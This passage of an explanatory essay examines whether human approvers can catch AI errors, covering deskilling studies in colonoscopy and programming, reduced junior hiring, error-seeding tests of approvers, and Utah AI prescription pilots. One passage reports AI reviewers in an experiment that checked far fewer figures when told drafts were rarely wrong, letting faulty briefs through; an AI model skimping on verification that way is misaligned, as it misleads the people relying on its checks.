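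Bainbridge argued that watching a process doesn't maintain the skills needed to take it over. An experienced operator adjusts a process with very few actions, and it settles smoothly at the new level, while an inexperienced operator overshoots and then overcorrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for some time may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. And the operator has to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which demands more skill than normal running does.

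New operators have a different problem. Bainbridge thought that people develop a working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results, and that they would understand and remember little of classroom teaching without practical exercises. The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand. She wrote that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

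She also considered computers that advise the operator, which is closer to approval. People who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in working things out. Requiring operators to write something down isn't enough to keep them involved, since those who had to log instrument readings could record the numbers without noticing what they were.

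Bainbridge's argument implies that better AI makes the problem worse, because approvers get less practice at catching errors. An approver who checks 1,000 outputs a year and catches 40% of errors will catch 20 if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but only two if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Her paper is an argument supported by studies of control rooms and cockpits. It explains why skill should decline, but it can't be used to estimate how much or how fast skill would decline in a hospital or a software company.

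### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on skilled people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that detects possible adenomas during the examination. They still did some examinations without it, so Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues could compare unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced with those in the three months after.

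*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports on 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, so the drop may have other causes. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. The centres were supposed to decide at random which examinations used AI, but Zhou points out that it is unclear whether they did so for every patient in the later group. If staff steered patients who seemed likely to have adenomas towards the AI, the detection rate in the examinations without AI would fall even if the doctors' skill had not changed. The researchers also didn't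 report how long the doctors spent inspecting the intestine, which can strongly affect how much they find.

The drop is harder to attribute to differences between the groups because the later group had more men (45% compared with 38%). Men have adenomas more often, so that difference alone should have raised the rate slightly.

Other measures of performance are less alarming. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the detection rate dropped in several centres and among most of the endoscopists, and that this pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". But the average endoscopist did only about 42 unaided examinations before AI was introduced and 34 afterwards, so one doctor's rate could easily move by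 ten percentage points by chance.

If the drop is real, the doctors may have searched less carefully rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like, which is unlikely to happen within three months to doctors with 28 years of experience. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which viewers moved their eyes over less of the picture when an AI system marked growths for them. Doctors who get used to waiting for the marks may keep waiting when the AI is off. An organisation could perhaps reverse this habit more easily than restore lost knowledge.

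A Norwegian trial supports the idea that any loss is temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth, or polyp, that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger:

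| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies (7 people) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 (6 people) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they were tested, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his co-authors on the Norwegian study suggest that a loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using AI.

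Other explanations are less comforting. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never formed a habit of relying on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were an average of 17 months further into their training by the end of the trial, and ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

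Both studies measured how well endoscopists search without AI. That skill is related to catching an AI's errors, which neither study measured. A doctor who searches less carefully would presumably also miss more of the growths that the AI fails to mark, but these studies can't show that, and they provide even less evidence about whether the doctor would reject false marks.

People do seem to forget skills over longer periods. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Unlike the Polish endoscopists, who regularly worked unaided throughout, the accountants had not practised while using the system.

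Skilled people can also lose familiarity with the particular work they are responsible for while keeping their general ability. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, found that incomplete checking of AI-written code was associated with a weaker understanding of that code. Shared team conventions also helped developers understand it, because code that follows familiar rules is easier to read even for someone who didn't write it. The paper concludes that people can learn to work well with AI on code, but don't reliably do so as they gain seniority.

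### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The best experiment on newcomers is a randomised trial with 52 programmers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so they were novices only in the library. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write a complete, correct solution. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible. Afterwards, the participants took a quiz on Trio without AI.

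The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while the group without it averaged 67% and scored higher at every level of coding experience. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, though everyone who had it finished the second task and four of the 26 people without it did not.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant had more errors to fix, a median of three compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio starts tasks and waits for them to finish, so fixing them required learning the library's central idea. This kind of practice fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition, since error messages give feedback within seconds and are hard to misread.

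The average conceals very different ways of using the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
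| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People in the first three rows learned about as much as those who worked without AI, or more. People who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it, so the useful effort seems to have been in understanding the code. People in the last row spent the most time and learned the least. They resemble an approver who asks one AI system whether another's draft is sound and passes on the answer.

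Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't show that asking about concepts causes learning. The people who asked such questions may already have been more curious or better programmers. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Only the overall comparison between people with and without AI used random assignment.

The quiz is closer to error detection than the colonoscopy measures are, because some of its questions required people to find errors in code. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to approve AI-written code that might be faulty, so the quiz too measured a related skill. They also compared scores across question types only after the fact, and they tested what people had learned just minutes after a one-hour session. A programmer who had to use Trio every day might catch up within a week.

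On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot, so people had to think at least enough to phrase a question. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need less involvement, to do more harm to learning. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) similarly reports that agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding.

### Whether newcomers still get the work

The programmers in the trial at least had a task to learn from. AI might also lead companies to hire fewer beginners, and those who aren't hired would miss that practice no matter how they would have used AI.

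Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

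Canadian figures seem to show otherwise. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. The job market has become much worse for young Canadians, but *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) finds that the weakness is concentrated among teenagers. Few teenagers have the kind of professional job in which AI could replace a trainee, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason. Royer and Tapp also attribute part of the decline to a slowing economy.

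These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't find a general loss of jobs either, and total employment in an occupation can grow while companies hire fewer beginners. The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed Canadians have found it harder to get work in highly exposed occupations, but people who already have such jobs have not been losing or leaving them noticeably more often than others. That could be an early version of the American pattern, or a sign that employers unsure about the economy have paused hiring. The gap in the payroll data fits the theory that AI is replacing beginners, but the data can't rule out other causes affecting the same occupations.

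If the American gap lasts, its effect on approval will take years to appear. Someone who would have started in 2026 would have had 15 years of practice by 2041. Until then, companies can rely on people who learned the work earlier, much as the automated plants Bainbridge described relied on their former manual operators. A company that judged by the quality of its current approvers would see no problem for most of that time.

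Young people who do get hired may also do different work. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers. They had begun turning to AI first for answers, and most said they learned less deeply that way than by reading, searching, and trial and error. Twelve of the 13 accounts indicated that the developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. The juniors still asked them about project conventions, business rules, and the overall design.

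This change could help or hurt hazard recognition. Approvers of AI-written code may most need to know the business rules and design decisions, and seniors might now have more time to explain them. But a junior's basic question can also prompt a senior to describe a time when the obvious approach lost a day's orders, and an AI assistant would answer the question without that story. The interviews don't show which effect is larger, and they rely on the juniors' own impressions of how much they learn.

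### Skills that nobody may need any more

One reply is that people have always let skills go when machines made them unnecessary. Satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their own way, but few would give it up. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less than it used to. The Claude Code sessions also support this reply, since understanding the subject made much more difference to success than being a programmer did.

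Some data from colonoscopy support the reply. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points when it is on, and reliance on it lowers the rate by six when it is off, patients are better off overall as long as AI assists more than about 43% of examinations. A hospital that always has the system running would lose nothing by this measure.

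However, the gain may be smaller than it looks. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some doctors in those trials may have already become worse at working unaided, which would make AI seem more helpful by comparison. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without examining how each trial was run. A three-month trial in Zhou's unit found no significant benefit from AI, and the unit stopped using it.

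The calculation also assumes that the doctor's only job is to find adenomas with the AI's help. If the doctor is there to catch what the AI misses, the hospital needs a doctor who can find adenomas unaided. A person can safely lose a skill when something other than their memory can reveal the error, as the proof checker Lean does for the steps of a proof.

It is hard to know in advance which skills meet that condition. Rinta-Kahila warns in Lenharo's article that programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well, and expects the same in accounting and law. A company that has let a skill disappear may discover that it needed the skill only when an unusual error gets through, and would then have nobody to teach it.

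### Practice cases from AI

AI could also give people more practice than ordinary work did. A trainee might wait years to see a serious omission in a pickling assessment, but an AI system could write fifty varied assessments in an afternoon, leave something out of each one, and reveal the omission as soon as the trainee had tried to find it.

Kahneman and Klein's first condition, that the cues in practice cases are the ones that matter in real work, is harder to meet. If the AI always leaves out the last item in a list, trainees will learn to look at the ends of lists. Sánchez cites a test in which clinical experts reviewed GPT-4's teaching summaries of 184 diseases, which linked causes to signs and symptoms. The experts judged 56% sufficient for teaching, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. GPT-4 is an old model and current ones probably do better, but someone who knows the field still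 has to check the material. Checking practice cases uses an expert's time more efficiently than checking live work, because many trainees can use each checked case.

Experts' own cases can also become teaching material. After the study of the neonatal nurses, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training programme on the early signs of infection. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely among nurses, but they give no figures on whether those who took it spotted infections sooner. A construction company could develop similar training by asking its few experienced acid workers about every near miss they remember.

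Some evidence suggests that feedback on missed errors helps. The programmers in the silent-defect experiment fixed more defects after seeing how their first solutions performed, though practice may explain part of that. Just working with a helpful AI seems to teach less. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps during the 651 examinations in which they saw the AI's marks, but they kept no measurable gain after the researchers removed the system. The marks showed them where to look before they had tried for themselves. A training version could wait until the doctor had finished searching a stretch of intestine and then show what they had missed.

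### Scheduled work without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, giving them time on a simulator. After the Polish study, experts similarly called for regular practice without AI, along with training and performance monitoring, according to The Decoder. But Mori, who worked on the study, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

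The Polish endoscopists had regular sessions without AI, because their centres continued to do some examinations that way, and their detection rate fell in those sessions. If AI caused the fall, unaided work is not enough to prevent it. Nothing suggests that the sessions were organised as practice, with a target or a review of what the doctor had missed. An organisation that schedules unaided work should probably add prompt feedback and track the results, because otherwise the sessions may reveal the decline without preventing it.

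It may also have trouble getting people to take part honestly. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning. The researchers solved the problem by changing recruitment platforms and checking screen recordings. These paid online participants had no reason to care about learning Trio, and professionals who value their skill may behave differently. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

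Simulation avoids the risk of practising on real patients or acid, and it can be cheap. Bainbridge wrote that a very primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that simple pictures can train people to spot some kinds of fault. Only fast physical reactions need a realistic simulator. An approver's equivalent might be to spend half an hour a month reviewing old assessments with known flaws, then check the results with a colleague who has the answers.

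Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and training on known faults doesn't teach people to deal with unknown ones. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies and giving people practice at solving problems with the information they have. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. An approver could be similarly unprepared if their practice folder contains twelve familiar omissions and they learn to check only for those.

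### Judging first as a form of practice

Independent-first review gives reviewers some practice during ordinary work, because they attempt every case themselves and see the AI's answer immediately afterwards. In the heart-sound trial, doctors who judged first caught no more of the AI's errors than the others did. An organisation could still have reason to require independent-first review if reviewers who keep forming their own judgements judge cases better five years later.

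In the earlier example, the expert was right unaided on 80% of the AI's errors and caught 48% of them. If years of AI-first review reduced the 80% to 60%, the catch rate would fall to 36% under the earlier formula. A procedure that prevented this decline would eventually let the expert catch 12 more of every 100 AI errors, even if it did not make the expert more willing to contradict the AI.

No one knows whether judging first would prevent the decline, because the trials of it measured how well reviewers did at the time, not how their skill developed over months or years. Shen and Tamkin's results are encouraging, since the people who fixed their own errors kept most of the learning. The Polish results are less encouraging, since unaided examinations did not protect the doctors' detection rate.

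The AI's answer is also imperfect feedback. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the expert's first answer disagreed with the AI's about 230 times, and the AI was right in 190 of those cases. A reviewer who accepted the AI's answer in every disagreement would usually learn something true. But in the other 40 cases the reviewer had been right, and would learn to distrust the judgements that catch the AI's errors. For at least a sample of disagreements, reviewers would need to find out who was right from another source, such as a biopsy result, a test on the real system or a colleague who knows the field.

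## How to test whether an approver catches errors

Testers can plant errors in the AI's work and measure what share of them the approver catches. Planted errors also help reviewers learn from disagreements, because reviewers learn most when somebody knows the right answer, and the tester always does.

### Designing the errors

A test has to be specific to a person and a kind of work. For the site manager, a tester could plant four kinds of error in hazard assessments:

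| | Building work | Acid work |
|---|---|---|
| Stated error | The load of bricks exceeds the scaffold's rating | The draft names hydrochloric acid, but the drum holds hydrofluoric |
| Omission | No guard rail on a flat roof | No calcium gluconate gel |

Comparing the columns shows how much the manager's catch rate drops outside building work, and comparing the rows shows whether omissions are harder to catch.

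Planted errors are best modeled on the AI's own past mistakes, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. In the *Counting the Bandages* experiment with AI reviewers, some planted errors copied a figure from another company in the same brief, so the same number appeared twice. Reviewers who could look up at least one line caught 89% of these, compared with 44–67% of the other kinds.

Someone who has handled acid should write the errors about acid. That person should also check the unaltered assessments for real mistakes, because otherwise a manager who finds one will be recorded as raising a false alarm. The manager can know that the company plants errors, but not where. A colleague must keep a list of the altered drafts and withdraw any that the manager approves before anyone works from it. If that seems too risky, the company can use assessments from finished jobs.

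A useful test needs many errors. Suppose the manager catches seven of ten errors in building work and two of ten in acid work. The true catch rates could plausibly be 35–93% for building work and 3–56% for acid work, so the difference may be due to chance. If the manager caught the same proportions of 50 errors of each kind, the ranges would narrow to 55–82% and 10–34%. Few site managers sign enough assessments to hide 100 errors among them, so a company would probably have to pool results from managers with similar backgrounds.

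If those rates held up, they would settle much of the dispute for that company. The manager's approval would be a real safeguard on building work and mostly false assurance on acid work. Giving the manager an AI critic for a random half of the assessments would show whether that help raises the catch rate on acid work to the level on building work. The company should decide in advance which catch rate and false alarm rate it will accept, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing result later.

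### False threats at airports

Airports already test security screeners this way. Screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of passengers' bags, and a system called threat image projection adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to some of them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the system gives screeners frequent feedback on their performance, which real threats are too rare to provide. Many countries require the system. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the fake threats must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work.

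Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88% of the false threats, but some of those threats may have been easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they considered about a third unrealistic. Some items seemed to float or pass through other objects, and others were in places no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for flaws in the images instead of weapons. An approver could likewise work out that the tester always removes something from the first-aid section.

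The airport used each false threat about 375 times a year on average, so it could judge how hard each was to spot by how often screeners missed it. A large company could reuse its seeded errors the same way and compare approvers who had faced equally difficult errors.

A company has to count an approver's false alarms as well as the errors caught, because an approver who objected to everything would catch every error. Airport staff would soon notice a screener who flagged every bag, since searching the bags again would hold up the queue, but an approver who objects to nearly everything may look conscientious.

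### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Counting the Bandages* cites a 2005 paper on this low-prevalence effect, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute the effect in baggage screening to a shift in how readily people respond. In signal detection terms, the threshold rises while sensitivity stays the same.

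The effect can make a test overstate an approver's catch rate. The approver in the earlier example, with a d′ of 1.8, caught 40% of errors at a false alarm rate of 2% and about 70% at a false alarm rate of 10%. If a test full of errors makes that approver more suspicious, the company may record a catch rate of 70% for someone who catches 40% in ordinary work.

Suppose an AI gets five of 1,000 outputs wrong and a tester adds 50 faulty ones. The approver sees 55 errors in 1,050 outputs, so errors are about ten times as common as before. The tester could instead make the added errors as rare as real ones, but would then need 10,000 outputs to include 50 of them.

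Airports avoid this problem by testing screeners continuously. False threats permanently raise the number of threats screeners see, so the test conditions are also the working conditions, and screeners may find more real weapons. An approver tested this way would spend about 5% of their time on planted errors. A company that can't spare that much time could plant errors at a high rate in some months and a low rate in others, then measure how far the catch rate falls. It should also report d′, which will carry over to ordinary work better than the catch rate if only the approver's threshold for flagging errors has changed.

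### Noticing an error and acting on it

How an organisation asks for objections affects how many it gets. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check whether a simulated AI had correctly copied figures from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. They flagged fewer figures and missed more errors than the others, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% compared with 66%). This requirement seems to have made people less willing to object without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. That reluctance could still be harmful where a missed error does much more damage than a false alarm.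 Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the AI's answers and another could correct the flagged ones.

About 44% of the participants had earlier completed a survey on their attitudes to AI. The sceptics among them caught more errors than the enthusiasts and, despite raising more false alarms, were more accurate overall. Sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, so this is a weak reason to choose approvers by their opinions of AI. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

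The kind of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors they could see only if they understood the reporting rules, even though the rules were on the screen. One correct figure looked wrong to people who didn't know there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted it. A company could therefore make the same approvers look good or bad by choosing different errors, so it should report the catch rate for each kind separately.

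*EduPanel* tested whether 12 experts could catch errors planted in AI ratings of teaching videos. The experts rated the videos before seeing the AI's scores, and the study recorded both what they thought of those scores and whether they changed their own. They caught 44% of the planted errors, and were more likely to notice a planted score the further it was from the AI's original, catching 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, and 17% after seeing a sound score.

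The experts often had good reason not to revise. An expert who has already given a fair rating should keep it after seeing a bad one from the AI. In an approval process, however, an approver who notices an error must block the output to stop it. A tester should therefore record the approver's doubts as well as the decision. An approver who had doubts but signed anyway may need more time or authority rather than more knowledge.

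The 44% is weak evidence about work outside the experts' fields, because the researchers excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. One video contained an unplanted error of this kind, which placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI caught the mistake. A test of approvers outside their field needs many errors of the kind this study excluded.

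### What a clean record shows

Organisations often have people approve everything at first and relax the checks if little goes wrong. In a Utah pilot, for example, an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

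Suppose the physicians review one prescription for each of the first 100 patients and approve them all. If their long-run rejection rate is r, the chance of no rejections in 100 is (1 − r)^100. That chance falls below 5% once r exceeds about 3%, so about 3% is the 95% upper bound on the share of prescriptions containing errors that these physicians can detect.

The bound on all errors is higher, because physicians don't reject the errors they miss. If they catch half of them, a 3% rejection rate corresponds to a 6% error rate. The catch rate also determines how long a clean record has to be:

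| Physicians' catch rate | Upper bound on all errors after 100 approvals and no rejections | Approvals without a rejection needed to bring the bound down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | about 300 |
| 50% | 6% | about 600 |
| 20% | 15% | about 1,500 |
| 0% | none | no number is enough |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not results from the pilot. The catch rate would be uncertain too. If the physicians had caught 10 of 20 seeded errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 27%, and the bound would then be about 11%.

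Approving everything might even be a reason for suspicion. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If physicians rejected 4% of prescriptions, they would approve 100 in a row less than 2% of the time. They may reject fewer than 4%, since a physician can disagree with a treatment and still consider it acceptable, but it would make sense to ask how closely they had looked after 100 straight approvals.

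Another Utah pilot makes agreement an explicit condition. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, and physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals before the company can move to looser checks, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. An unsafe system is more likely to meet this condition if the physicians miss its errors. Suppose 12 of the 250 renewals are wrong and the physicians raise no false alarms. Catching three of the errors would put agreement at 98.8%, which meets the condition, while catching nine would put it at 96.4%, which doesn't.

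Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in a third pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended. That figure came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes physician approval of every renewal as one of the measures "designed to replicate the standard of care", and adds that clinicians further review each disagreement for risk. But when a physician overlooks the AI's error, there is no disagreement to review. The state could estimate how often that happens by seeding a few dozen renewals with errors.

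### How much checking is worth paying for

Whether a catch rate is good enough depends on how much damage a missed error does. Suppose an approver takes 15 minutes to review an output, the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and the approver catches 40% of the errors. The approver then catches one error per 50 outputs on average, which takes 12.5 hours of review. Ignoring the time spent on false alarms and repairs, the review is worthwhile if a missed error does more damage than losing 12.5 hours of work. If the approver catches only 10% of the errors, that threshold rises to 50 hours.

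*Counting the Bandages* uses a similar calculation to estimate when an AI has become too reliable to be worth checking. In its model, each additional minute spent reviewing a draft is likely to reveal less than the one before. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts exceeds κ / (c − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an error when the draft contains one, c is the time lost if an error goes undetected, and R is the time needed to repair an error the reviewer finds. If an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, but loses 10 hours if undetected, the threshold is about 0.85% of drafts.

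To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below this threshold, a company would need about 350 audited drafts with no errors. If an escaped error led to a loss of 1,000 hours instead, the company would need about 36,000 such drafts. Few companies will ever have such a record for work that can seriously injure someone, so most would have to keep checking that work. The calculation also assumes that the audits find every error.

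For the site manager, κ is very large, because hours of rereading would not reveal the missing gel. The formula therefore implies that the manager's checking isn't worth the time, even though the draft is still just as dangerous. The company should spend the money on a reviewer who could find the error quickly.

The paper also tested what happens when its AI reviewers trust the drafts too much, though the results may not apply to people. In one set of briefs, 30% contained an error. When the researcher told the reviewers the true rate, no errors escaped. When told the rate was 3%, the reviewers looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the values the experiment assigned to time and errors, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes later. Telling the reviewers to treat the 3% as unverified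 hardly helped, since 17.5% of briefs still went out with an error.

People may respond to such claims similarly. The doctors in the heart-sound trial had heard that their AI was 96% accurate, and many abandoned correct answers when it contradicted them. A company that has measured how often its AI is wrong on a particular kind of work should give approvers that figure instead of the developer's general accuracy claim.

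### When an approver fails

When screeners score poorly, airports train them and test them again. That is sensible when screeners miss things they should know, and it would suit a site manager who overlooked missing guard rails. But a manager who failed only on acid work would have to learn a good deal of chemistry to pass, so the company could more easily send those assessments to someone who already knows it. The company could use the test results to decide which kinds of work to send, instead of relying on the manager to feel unsure.

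Adding a second reader helps most if the two people miss different errors, as the nurses and physicians in the morphine simulation did. The company can check whether they do by giving both readers the same seeded errors. The best second reader may be someone who scores lower overall but catches what the first one misses.

The company could also limit what the AI may do. Nolla's system can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't cover severe acne. Legion's cannot change doses, and must hand a patient over to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The site manager's company could likewise let its AI draft assessments for building work, but use a form written by a specialist for anything involving acid. Such limits rule out some errors that an approver would otherwise have to catch. They work only if the system recognises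 the cases it should hand over, so a tester should also plant cases that fall just outside the limits.

Some errors, like those of the sepsis model, show up only when an organisation follows outcomes across many cases. Doctronic sends Utah regular reports on its pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state after about three months, but it is too early for firm conclusions.

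Rare harms take a long time to show up this way. At the earlier rate of one burn in 500 pickling jobs, a company would need about 1,500 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one burn. A supplier or an insurer might see that many jobs, but a single site manager never will, and this method reveals the problem only after somebody has been hurt. It would be faster to record at the start of every pickling job whether the gel is on site.
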